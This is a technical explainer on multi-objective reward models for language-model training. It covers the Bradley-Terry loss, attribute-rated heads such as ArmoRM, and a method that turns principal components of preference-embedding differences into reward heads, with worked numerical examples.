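# Multi-objective reward models built from components of preference embeddings

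## Preference pairs, reward models and embeddings

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response's quality. Developers usually fit it to people's choices between two responses, then use its scores as a training signal for language models. Most reward models return one score. A multi-objective reward model returns several, such as one for detail and one for humour, which a developer or user can weight to suit a purpose. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to get many scores using only people's choices between two responses. This section explains how choices become a score, why that score corresponds to a direction in space, and what goes wrong when there is only one direction.

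### From choices to a score

Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model to produce responses that score well. This process is now one part of the training that follows pretraining, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

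The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains that developers can collect comparisons on a larger scale than written examples because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. A pair doesn't record how much better the chosen response was, or why the annotator chose it. The annotator may have mistaken length for helpfulness or rewarded a confident answer that was wrong, and two reasonable annotators may simply disagree (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If all the rejected responses are plainly bad, the pairs can teach a model about format and refusals but very little about subtle factual errors (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

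The standard bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each item has a positive strength $p$, and a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ turns this into

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reward gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means 95%. To fit a reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the observed choices are as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of

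$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The loss is 0.05 for a pair with a gap of 3 in the right direction, 0.69 for a tie, and 3.05 for a gap of 3 in the wrong direction, so the pairs that the model gets wrong by a wide margin influence the fit most.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and neither does adding a different constant for each prompt, because both responses in a pair share a prompt. A raw score of 4 therefore has no meaning on its own. The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, which is 0.5 on average for random guessing.

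### A preference as a direction

The usual reward model is a language model with one small layer on top. The language model processes the prompt and response, and its internal state at the last token is a list of $d$ numbers, the embedding $\phi(x,y)$. In Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, $d$ is 2,048; in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B it is 4,096. The small layer is a reward head, a weight vector $w$ of the same length, and the reward is the dot product

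$$r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y).$$

Developers normally train the language model and the head together. Suppose instead that they freeze the language model, so that it serves only as a feature extractor and $w$ is all that is left to fit. The reward gap for a pair then simplifies:

$$w\cdot\phi(x,y^+) - w\cdot\phi(x,y^-) = w\cdot z, \qquad z = \phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-).$$

The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(w\cdot z)$. It depends on the two embeddings only through their difference $z$, so a dataset of half a million pairs reduces to half a million vectors. This is logistic regression, the textbook method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with one added symmetry. Swapping the two responses turns $z$ into $-z$ and a predicted probability $p$ into $1-p$. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) build this symmetry into their analysis in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.

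The product $w \cdot z$ is positive when the angle between the two vectors is less than 90 degrees, so the head ranks a pair correctly when $z$ points into the same half of the space as $w$. Doubling the length of $w$ makes every predicted probability more extreme but doesn't change any ranking. Accuracy therefore depends only on the direction of $w$, and Luo and colleagues fix its length at one. On this account, a preference is a direction in embedding space. Subtracting one embedding from the other removes whatever they have in common. Because the extractor is frozen, a linear head can use only the distinctions that the extractor already represents along straight lines.

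### Two groups with opposite tastes

Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, detail and formality. Half the users always choose the more detailed of two answers, the other half always choose the less detailed one, and nobody cares about formality. Four pairs are enough to show what happens when a developer pools all the users' choices.

| Who chose | $z$ = (detail, formality) | Score gap, pooled head | Score gap, head (1, 0) | Score gap, head (0, 1) |
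| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detail group | (3, 1) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Detail group | (3, −1) | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Terse group | (−3, 1) | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Terse group | (−3, −1) | 0 | −3 | −1 |

The pool contains $-z$ for every $z$. A head that gives one of them a score gap of $t$ gives the other a gap of $-t$, and their combined loss $\log(1+e^{-t}) + \log(1+e^{t})$ is smallest at $t=0$. The best single head is therefore the zero vector, which ties every pair and is at chance for both groups, even though each group's taste is perfectly consistent and the embedding captures it perfectly. Real samples never balance exactly, but with thousands of coordinates, small chance imbalances in the other coordinates can outweigh whatever signal remains on the detail axis, leaving the head near chance for everyone again.

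If the detail group supplies 60% of the pairs, the best head always scores the detailed answer higher, by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. It therefore predicts the majority's choice every time and gets every minority choice wrong, and more data of the same kind only makes that outcome more certain. The model has no way to represent a group. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that fitting one Bradley-Terry model treats differences between users as noise around an agreed ranking.

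*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a known theorem that, given unlimited data and freedom to give each response any score, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. With two candidate answers this is the same as majority rule, but with more it can differ. Suppose the example also includes a middling answer and a poor one. The detail group ranks the four answers detailed, middling, poor, terse, and the equally large terse group ranks them terse, middling, poor, detailed. The middling answer always beats the poor one and beats each of the other two half the time, so its Borda score is 2/3, while the detailed and terse answers each score 1/2. Optimising a language model on that reward therefore pushes it towards the middling answer,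 which is nobody's first choice.

A more flexible reward function doesn't remove the limitations of a single score. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the loss of any single Bradley-Terry model, however flexible, when the data mix several groups. The bound consists of an entropy term plus a term that grows with the variance between the groups' average choice probabilities and with the size of the smallest group. It is loose because it averages over pairs before comparing groups. In the balanced example above, both averages are one half, so the variance term is zero even though the groups disagree about every pair. The cancellation argument is stronger in that case.

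In practice, single heads sometimes perform no better than chance. Luo and colleagues trained one on frozen embeddings from Gemma-2B-RM, a small open reward model, with about 550,000 pairs from mixed sources. Its accuracy was 0.881 on test pairs about scientific rigour, but 0.506 on pairs about user-friendliness and 0.467 on Chat Hard, a deliberately difficult part of the RewardBench benchmark. Opposed tastes in the training data would explain the two low scores, but other causes are possible. A head on embeddings from a larger reward model, Llama3-8B-RM, got about 0.7 on user-friendliness, so the quality of the embeddings evidently matters too.

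### Several heads and a weighted sum

The obvious repair is to keep several heads $w_1, \dots, w_K$ and score each response with all of them. The resulting list of $K$ scores is the reward vector. A particular user's reward is then a weighted sum,

$$r_{\text{user}}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} k_i\,\big(w_i\cdot\phi(x,y)\big) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K} k_i w_i\Big)\cdot\phi(x,y).$$

The right-hand side shows that a weighted sum of linear heads is a single linear head whose direction is specific to the user. In the example, the head (1, 0) fits the detail group with weight 1 and the terse group with weight −1.

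This formula is no more expressive than giving each user a separate $w$. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) models people that way, with a personal weight vector over shared features for each type of person. The formula's advantage is that it leaves fewer numbers to estimate. A separate $w$ on Gemma-2B embeddings has 2,048 unknowns, far too many to estimate from a handful of choices, whereas ten good heads require only ten weights. The method then depends on having good heads, and one candidate source is principal component analysis.

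### What principal component analysis does

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. It first subtracts the mean from each point, which centres the data on zero, then computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the variances of the coordinates. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of two centred coordinates, which is positive when they tend to rise and fall together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

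For any direction $a$ of length one, the variance of the cloud along $a$ is $a^\top\Sigma a$. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that maximising this quantity leads to the equation

$$\Sigma a = \lambda a.$$

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. Multiplying it by the matrix scales it by a factor $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, and keeps it on the same line. The eigenvalue equals the variance along that direction. In *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, Shlens (2014) describes a search that finds the direction of greatest variance, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all those already found, until there are as many directions as coordinates. These directions are the principal components. They are orthogonal, and the positions of the cloud's points along any two of them are uncorrelated.

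Someone has to examine a component before it can be named. For example, Jolliffe and Cadima analyze nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and weights all nine measurements with the same sign, so it represents overall size. The second accounts for 16.7% and gives the three length measurements the opposite sign from the other six, so it represents an aspect of shape.

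Applied to the four differences in the table, the method gives

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with the detail axis as first component (eigenvalue 9) and the formality axis as second (eigenvalue 1). The opposed groups, who cancelled each other in the Bradley-Terry fit, now reinforce each other, because $z$ and $-z$ contribute the same products to the covariance matrix. In a real embedding the detail axis would run obliquely across thousands of unnamed coordinates, and the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ would give it away.

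The method finds the axis but doesn't determine which end is better. If $a$ solves the eigenvector equation, so does $-a$, and software may return either. The sign hardly matters in the teeth example, but in a reward head it determines whether detailed or terse answers score higher, so it has to be chosen using information other than the covariance matrix.

The components also depend on scale, so multiplying one coordinate by 100 turns the first component towards it. Shlens stresses that treating the directions of largest variance as the interesting ones is an assumption. It can fail here because responses can differ greatly in ways that no user cares about.

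### Where the heads come from

The heads of a reward vector come mainly from attribute ratings or from choices between responses. People, or a language model acting as judge, can rate responses for attributes such as helpfulness or correctness, and a developer can fit one head to each named attribute. But detailed ratings cost much more to collect than choices, they cover only a few attributes chosen in advance, and a language-model judge can add its own biases. Choices are far more numerous and don't come with a list of attributes. Shen and colleagues infer hidden groups from them and fit a reward function to each, while Luo and colleagues use the principal components of the embedding differences as heads. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses both kinds of data in one model, with a single head trained on choices and a multi-attribute head trained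 on ratings. Heads inferred from choices alone have no labels, so someone still has to find out what, if anything, each one measures.

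## Reward heads trained on rated attributes

The established way to get several reward heads is to train one on annotators' ratings of each attribute, such as helpfulness or correctness, so each head has a name from the start.

### From ratings to heads

Two datasets from 2023, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, recur in this work. For HelpSteer, about 200 annotators in the United States graded roughly 37,000 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored 240,000 responses for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and added an overall score.

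Turning grades into choices loses information, because a pair graded 1 and 5 becomes indistinguishable from one graded 2 and 3 (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*). Grades also set the absolute level of a score, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). A predicted helpfulness grade of 3 out of 4 therefore means the same thing on every prompt, at least if the annotators graded consistently.

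Fitting the heads is ordinary least squares. If $D_i$ is the set of responses with a grade $s_i$ for attribute $i$, then

$$w_i = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_i} \big(w\cdot\phi(x,y) - s_i(x,y)\big)^2 .$$

When the feature extractor is frozen, the heads don't affect each other, so a developer can compute the embeddings once and fit each head separately on a CPU.

### Nineteen heads and a gate

The best worked example is ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), which Wang, Xiong and colleagues released in 2024. They took a Llama-3 8B reward model that several of them had earlier helped to train on choices, froze it, and fitted 19 new heads to about 585,000 rated examples from eight datasets. HelpSteer's scale runs from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback's from 1 to 10, so they rescaled every grade to between 0 and 1. They gave HelpSteer's and UltraFeedback's helpfulness grades separate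 heads because different judges had applied different rubrics. No response has all 19 grades, so the loss for each response covers only the grades it has.

Most of the heads correlated strongly with verbosity, which means that a plain average of them would favour long answers. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score $r_{\text{verb}}$ from each score:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verb}}.$$

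The researchers chose each $\lambda_i$ so that $r_i'$ has zero rank correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback data. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 for helpfulness. Answer A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity, and answer B scores 0.7 and 0.3. The correction lowers A's helpfulness score to 0.35 and B's to 0.55, so B now ranks higher. The correlation is zero only on average over the reference data, so the correction can penalise the better responses to a prompt that needs a long answer.

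The last part is the gate, a small neural network that takes the embedding of the prompt alone and outputs 19 weights $g_i(x)$. None of the weights is negative and they sum to 1. The final reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y).$$

Safety can then get a large weight for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and a very small one for a maths problem. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate on about a million preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping everything else frozen. ArmoRM therefore learns the new heads from ratings and how to weight them from preference pairs.

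This doesn't help with users who want opposite things. In the earlier example, one group prefers detailed answers and the other prefers terse ones. The gate's weights depend only on the prompt, so both groups get the same weights when they ask the same question. The terse group would also need a negative weight on detail, which the gate can't produce. A developer could replace the gate with weights set separately for each user, as in language models steered by attribute weights, but would then need a way to obtain those weights. Any weighted sum also has the problem that a high enough score on one attribute makes up for a low score on another. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) object in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that helpfulness shouldn't make up for a privacy violation.

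On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size and 89.3 for a 340-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 ratings. The largest gains over Bradley-Terry were on Chat Hard (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3), while the score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The comparison doesn't include a single-head model trained on ArmoRM's extra data, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from having many heads.

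Other researchers have since used ArmoRM as a source of ready-made objectives. For instance, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains a small language model on mixtures of ArmoRM's outputs and tests it on five of those outputs, including three not used in training.

### Training on ratings and choices together

Because ArmoRM's extractor stays frozen, the ratings can't improve its embeddings. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* removes that restriction by training the extractor, a single head $w_S$ and a set of attribute heads $W$ all at once, on the sum of two losses:

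$$-\log\sigma(w_S\cdot z) \;+\; \big\lVert W^\top\phi(x,y) - s\big\rVert^2 .$$

The first term averages over preference pairs and the second over rated responses, where $s$ is the list of grades. The two datasets needn't share any prompts or responses.

With Mistral 7B and HelpSteer2's roughly 20,000 rated responses, the average of the attribute heads scored 66.0 on RewardBench. Adding 40,000 preference pairs raised it to 79.9. Nearly all the improvement was in ordinary chat (from 71.8 to 94.4) and safety (from 54.3 to 83.6), while Chat Hard and reasoning rose by less than two points each. Adding the ratings to the single head's preference pairs raised its score from 68.5 to 77.8. An 8B version with a gate tied ArmoRM at 90.4 on an average that excludes RewardBench's older test sets, although ArmoRM had used about 16 times as much data.

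The joint model was also more robust to optimisation. The researchers sampled up to 405 responses per prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and scored it with a separate 7B reward model. On prompts unlike the training data, combining a single-head model with a separately trained attribute model did worse than the single-head model alone, because the attribute model was too weak. The jointly trained model kept improving as the number of samples grew.

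The theory behind the method is less convincing than these results. Its first theorem gives a lower bound on the average attribute score, $r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon$, where $r_s$ is the single head's score. But the theorem assumes bounded embeddings, and both scores are linear functions of them, so the inequality always holds for a large enough $\varepsilon$. The bound is therefore informative only when $\varepsilon$ is small. The benchmarks are also limited because they score a combination of the attribute heads, which shows whether the heads jointly track general quality but not whether the correctness head got better at judging correctness.

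### Modelling disagreement between raters

A linear head predicts a single grade, but raters often disagree about the grade. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that in HelpSteer2's individual annotations, the helpfulness grades for one response span at least two points out of four in 43% of cases. The paper's alternative to a linear head starts from 19 random numbers and removes noise from them in ten steps, conditioned on the response's embedding, to produce one plausible reward vector. Doing this 32 times gives a spread of vectors. Averaging over all the samples and attributes gives an ordinary score.

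This diffusion reward model was trained on ArmoRM's ratings, using the extractor from FsfairX, a single-head model of the kind ArmoRM started from. The table shows averages of six scores from five newer benchmarks.

| Reward model | Training data for the head or heads | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX, one head | Choices | 64.3 |
| ArmoRM, 19 heads and a gate | Ratings, then choices for the gate | 62.3 |
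| Diffusion reward model | 569,000 rated examples | 66.2 |
| Diffusion reward model | 284,000 rated examples | 65.1 |
| Diffusion reward model | 273,000 preference pairs | 65.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one score | Choices | 76.9 |

The diffusion model's lead of 3.9 points over ArmoRM is somewhat fragile. More than half of it comes from one benchmark, RMB, and ArmoRM is slightly ahead on RewardBench v2, which the researchers used to tune their settings. The two models also combine their 19 scores differently, so the type of head isn't the only difference.

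In the table, ArmoRM, with its 19 heads and gate, scores two points below FsfairX, which has a single head, so the advantage it had on RewardBench in 2024 doesn't carry over to these tests. ArmoRM also did worse as a training signal. When Wang, He and colleagues trained the same language model against each reward, it scored 71.5 with ArmoRM, 73.6 with FsfairX and 74.8 with the diffusion model on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The strongest model in the table returns one score and learned from choices. The researchers note that they trained on a few hundred thousand examples, whereas industrial reward models use tens of millions of preferences.

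### Testing the embeddings

A linear head can score correctness only if the embeddings already separate correct responses from incorrect ones, however good the ratings are. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark MRMBench to test for this. They freeze a reward model, discard its head, and train a linear classifier on its embeddings to predict one attribute at a time. The six attributes are harmlessness and the five from HelpSteer. Each task has roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and comes in an easy version with two classes and a hard version with three.

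No reward model did well on every attribute. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, the best 8B model in the main results, averaged 67.0% on the hard version, compared with 62.0% for a baseline using LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. It beat the baseline by 12 points on harmlessness but by only about one point each on coherence and verbosity.

Results on the easy version need more caution. Complexity scores are around 91%, but the extended version of *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) reports that 12,016 of the 13,875 training examples belong to the "basic" class. Five of the models in the main results score exactly 90.9%, which suggests that their classifiers answer "basic" every time.

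MRMBench seems to predict how useful a reward model will be. Wang, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each one to train the same language model. Accuracy on MRMBench correlated at 0.89 with the language model's overall win rate, compared with 0.34 for RewardBench. The sample was small, and the ten models came from only two base models.

### What ratings cost

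HelpSteer2 shows how much work it takes to collect attribute ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues had about 1,000 annotators rate responses on five attributes, with an average of 3.41 annotators per response. The researchers and their contractor then discarded about half of the annotations. That left 21,362 rated responses, or 10,681 pairs, whereas Luo and colleagues had about 550,000 pairs labeled only with the preferred response. Even after this filtering, agreement between annotators varied by attribute. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for both coherence and complexity.

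It is unclear whether good ratings are worth the effort. A Llama 3 70B model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 on RewardBench's main categories, while the same model trained on HH-RLHF, an older and much larger set of choices, scored 73.9. But HelpSteer2 also has newer and better responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the ratings. The diffusion experiments come closer to isolating it. In those, training on 273,000 preference pairs worked slightly better than training on 284,000 rated examples, though the datasets still aren't perfectly matched, since their prompts differ and each pair contains two responses.

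A developer can save money by having a language model write the grades, as with UltraFeedback, but the heads then inherit that model's biases. Such a bias may explain why ArmoRM's heads correlate strongly with verbosity, since the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity is only 0.06 in HelpSteer2's human ratings. However, the two datasets contain different responses, which could also explain the difference. Providers' terms of use also forbid developers from using a model's output to build competing models, which limits what companies can do with GPT-4's grades.

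Someone also has to choose the attributes before collecting any data. None of ArmoRM's 19 heads measures fairness. The extended version of the MRMBench paper adds fairness as a seventh task, which required GPT-4o to label another 12,200 training examples. A classifier trained on ArmoRM's embeddings then reached 77.6% accuracy on two nearly balanced classes. The embeddings therefore contained usable information about fairness, but ArmoRM had no head to extract it. Decomposed reward models are an attempt to find directions for such attributes without choosing a list first.

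Heads trained on attributes with different names can still score responses similarly. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.943, so a linear fit on one explains 89% of the variance in the other. Two heads fitted to these grades will rank most responses the same way. Their weights are therefore hard to estimate from a user's choices, because the predicted choices are almost the same however the weight is divided between them.

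### The case for named heads

The main argument for ratings is that people can check the result. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward that comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who sees that breakdown can spot the bias towards long answers and change the weights. Developers can also test a correctness head directly by comparing its scores with correctness ratings it wasn't trained on. A head inferred from choices has to be interpreted before anyone can test it this way.

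Known attributes can also help identify less reliable rewards. Wang, Huo and colleagues computed typical embeddings for the classes of their six attributes. While training a language model by reinforcement learning, they discarded any response whose embedding was far from all of these embeddings, reasoning that its reward probably depended on something other than the six attributes. The resulting model beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with about 57% for ordinary training and 54% when the same number of responses were discarded at random.

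Each head is named for the attribute that annotators were asked to rate, which may not be what their ratings measured. If their correctness grades are nearly interchangeable with their helpfulness grades, a developer who increases the weight on "correctness" mostly increases the weight on whatever the annotators found helpful.

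## Turning principal components into reward heads

Luo and colleagues compute the heads of a decomposed reward model (DRM) directly from the embeddings of preference pairs. Most of the work is running a frozen model over the data, and the rest is standard linear algebra.

### The algorithm

The inputs are $N$ preference pairs and a frozen feature extractor $\phi$ whose embeddings have $d$ coordinates.

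1. Run the extractor on each prompt with its chosen response, then on the same prompt with its rejected response.
2. Subtract the second embedding from the first to get the embedding difference $z_i$. With Luo and colleagues' data and Gemma-2B, this gives a matrix with about 550,000 rows and 2,048 columns.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of the rows and factor it as $\Sigma = W\Lambda W^\top$. The columns of $W$ are the principal components $w_1, \dots, w_d$, and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ contains their eigenvalues, from largest to smallest.
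4. Use each component as a reward head, $r_i(x,y) = w_i\cdot\phi(x,y)$.
5. Keep the components with the largest eigenvalues, and add the negative of each one as a further head.

The components come from differences between embeddings, but each head scores one response at a time. Its score therefore includes whatever the prompt contributes to the embedding along $w_i$. That contribution tends to cancel between two responses to the same prompt, so the scores are most meaningful for comparing such responses.

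Step 4 gives 2,048 heads for Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Llama3-8B. Together they span the whole embedding space, so every linear reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{d} k_i w_i, \qquad k_i = w_i\cdot w .$$

This includes the head that Bradley-Terry training would have found. But any $d$ orthogonal directions, even random ones, have the same property, so a developer who kept every component would gain no expressive power from using principal components. Principal components are useful because they are ordered, which gives the developer a rule for discarding most of them. In their main comparisons, Luo and colleagues use the first 50 components and their negatives, for a total of 100 heads. Every reward built from these heads lies in a 50-dimensional subspace of Gemma-2B's 2,048-dimensional embedding space, so no choice of weights can capture a user preference that lies outside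 it.

### What is trained, and what it costs

The method keeps the extractor's parameters fixed and calculates the heads directly, without gradient descent, so there is no learning rate or number of epochs to tune. Luo and colleagues used the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard Python library. A developer mainly has to choose the extractor, the data and how many components to keep.

Nearly all the computation is in step 1, which runs the extractor about 1.1 million times, twice for each pair. For Gemma-2B, the embedding differences fill about 4.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Computing their covariance matrix takes roughly as much arithmetic as running Gemma-2B on a thousand tokens, the length of a few responses.

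A single head trained on the same frozen embeddings also requires step 1. Luo and colleagues trained theirs for one pass through the data in batches of 16, or about 34,000 small updates to 2,048 weights. The DRM therefore saves little computation compared with that baseline. It saves much more compared with fine-tuning a separate reward model for each user or paying annotators to rate attributes. Scoring a response also takes little extra computation, since fifty heads on Gemma-2B embeddings add about 100,000 multiplications to a normal run of the model and the negative heads need only a change of sign.

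### An example with four pairs

Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, detail and warmth, and the data consist of four differences: (3, 1), (1, 3), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). In the first two pairs, the chosen response has more of both qualities. In the third, the user chose a more detailed but colder response, and in the fourth, a warmer but less detailed one. Leaving out the step that centres the data for the moment, the average products of the coordinates are

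$$M = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} z_i z_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3.75 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 3.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each diagonal entry is (9 + 1 + 4 + 1)/4, and each off-diagonal entry is (3 + 3 − 2 − 2)/4. Multiplying $M$ by (1, 1) gives (4.25, 4.25), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (3.25, −3.25), so both vectors are eigenvectors. Scaled to length one, they give the heads $w_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 4.25, and $w_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 3.25.

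| $z$ = (detail, warmth) | Score gap, $w_1$ | Score gap, $w_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| (1, 3) | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| (2, −1) | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| (−1, 2) | 0.71 | −2.12 |

The first head adds detail and warmth, and it ranks all four pairs correctly. The second subtracts warmth from detail and gets two pairs right and two wrong. It would be useless as a reward for everyone, but it captures a disagreement, since the choices in the first and third pairs lean towards detail and the other two lean towards warmth. Each head's eigenvalue is the average of the squared gaps in its column, so a direction on which users disagree can have nearly as large an eigenvalue as one on which they agree.

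A single trained head could do just as well on these four pairs, since $w_1$ already ranks them all correctly. The second head becomes useful when one response has more detail and the other has more warmth. Suppose response A has 2 more units of detail than response B and 3 fewer units of warmth. The first head gives A a gap of −0.71, so it ranks B higher for every user. For a user who cares only about detail, the sum $w_1 + w_2$ points along the detail axis and gives A a gap of 2.83, which correctly ranks A higher. For a user who cares only about warmth, $w_1 - w_2$ gives A a gap of −4.24. If users are split evenly between these two preferences, half need a positive weight on $w_2$ and half need a negative one.

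### Why each head needs its negative

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and scikit-learn sets it by a numerical convention unrelated to preferences. In the example, scikit-learn might return $(-1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ as the first component, and that head would get every pair wrong.

Reversing the sign of a head reverses all its rankings. If $w$ ranks 30% of pairs correctly, $-w$ ranks the other 70% correctly, ties aside. A component with very low accuracy is therefore as useful as one with very high accuracy, as long as the developer has a few labelled pairs for choosing the sign.

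The list also has to include the negatives because of how Luo and colleagues combine the heads. They use a weighting rule from *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), under which all the weights are positive and sum to one. As with ArmoRM's gate, no head can have a negative weight. If the list contains both $w$ and $-w$, the component's effective weight is the weight on $w$ minus the weight on $-w$, which can have either sign.

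### Centring the differences

The example left out centring, but scikit-learn's default settings include it. Luo and colleagues' derivation also assumes that the embedding differences average to zero, and they note that normalisation can ensure this. Here, centring has an unusual side effect. The mean of $z$, written $\mu$, is the average difference between a chosen and a rejected response, so it reflects what people's choices have in common. Centring removes its contribution from the matrix:

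$$\Sigma = M - \mu\mu^\top .$$

In the four-pair example, $\mu$ is (1.25, 1.25), and the covariance matrix becomes

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.1875 & -1.0625 \\ -1.0625 & 2.1875 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors are the same as before, but the eigenvalue of $w_1$ has fallen from 4.25 to 1.125, while that of $w_2$ is still 3.25, so $w_2$ now comes first. A developer who kept only one component would now keep $w_2$, which captures the disagreement, and discard $w_1$, which ranks every pair correctly. In less symmetrical data, the eigenvectors would change too.

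Centring changes which components come first, but it doesn't change how a given head ranks responses, because subtracting the same vector from every embedding doesn't change the differences between scores. Centring also doesn't seem to have removed the shared preference in Luo and colleagues' data, since the first component had the highest overall accuracy of the top 100 heads on both of their reward-model backbones. A developer who doesn't want to rely on that could add $-z$ to the dataset for every $z$, which would make the mean exactly zero and the covariance matrix equal to $M$.

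### An earlier search for wellbeing

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024), a year before the DRM paper, Freire, Tan and colleagues used principal components to look for a single human value. Their data came from the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments. Each item is a pair of short scenarios, and crowdworkers judged which was more pleasant. In one pair, someone eats either an apple that turns out to be sour or a laundry detergent pod.

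Freire and colleagues embedded the scenarios, computed the principal components, and fitted a logistic regression to predict from the components which scenario was more pleasant. With only one component, the labels determine little more than its sign and a classification threshold. Even so, the regression was 73.9% accurate using only the first component from text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI embedding model. BERT-large, an older language model, had reached 74.6% after fine-tuning on the full training set. With 300 components, the best accuracy was 81.8%.

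The researchers computed the components both from the embeddings of individual scenarios and from the difference between the two embeddings in each pair, as the DRM does. Using differences was slightly better on average, but the effect varied between model families, so they drew only a low-confidence conclusion. The 73.9% result came from individual scenarios.

This is encouraging for the DRM, but Freire and colleagues had an easier problem. The dataset's creators chose scenarios that vary in pleasantness, and Freire and colleagues acknowledge that this selection is a form of supervision. When a dataset varies mainly in one respect, the direction of greatest variance has a good chance of matching it. Luo and colleagues instead apply the method to a broad mixture of chat data, where responses can differ in length, topic, format and much else. Freire and colleagues also rescaled every embedding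 coordinate to the same variance, whereas scikit-learn's default does not, so coordinates with a large spread have more influence on the DRM's components.

### Training data and backbones

Luo and colleagues took their roughly 550,000 preference pairs from a public mixture that other researchers had assembled for training reward models. The mixture includes human choices from HH-RLHF and GPT-labelled preferences from UltraFeedback. The algorithm can use data like these even when nobody recorded who made each choice.

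They tested three backbones. Two are reward models, Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM, from which they used only the embeddings. The third, gemma-2-9b-it, is a Google language model trained to follow instructions rather than to score responses, so it tests whether the method works with a backbone that isn't a reward model.

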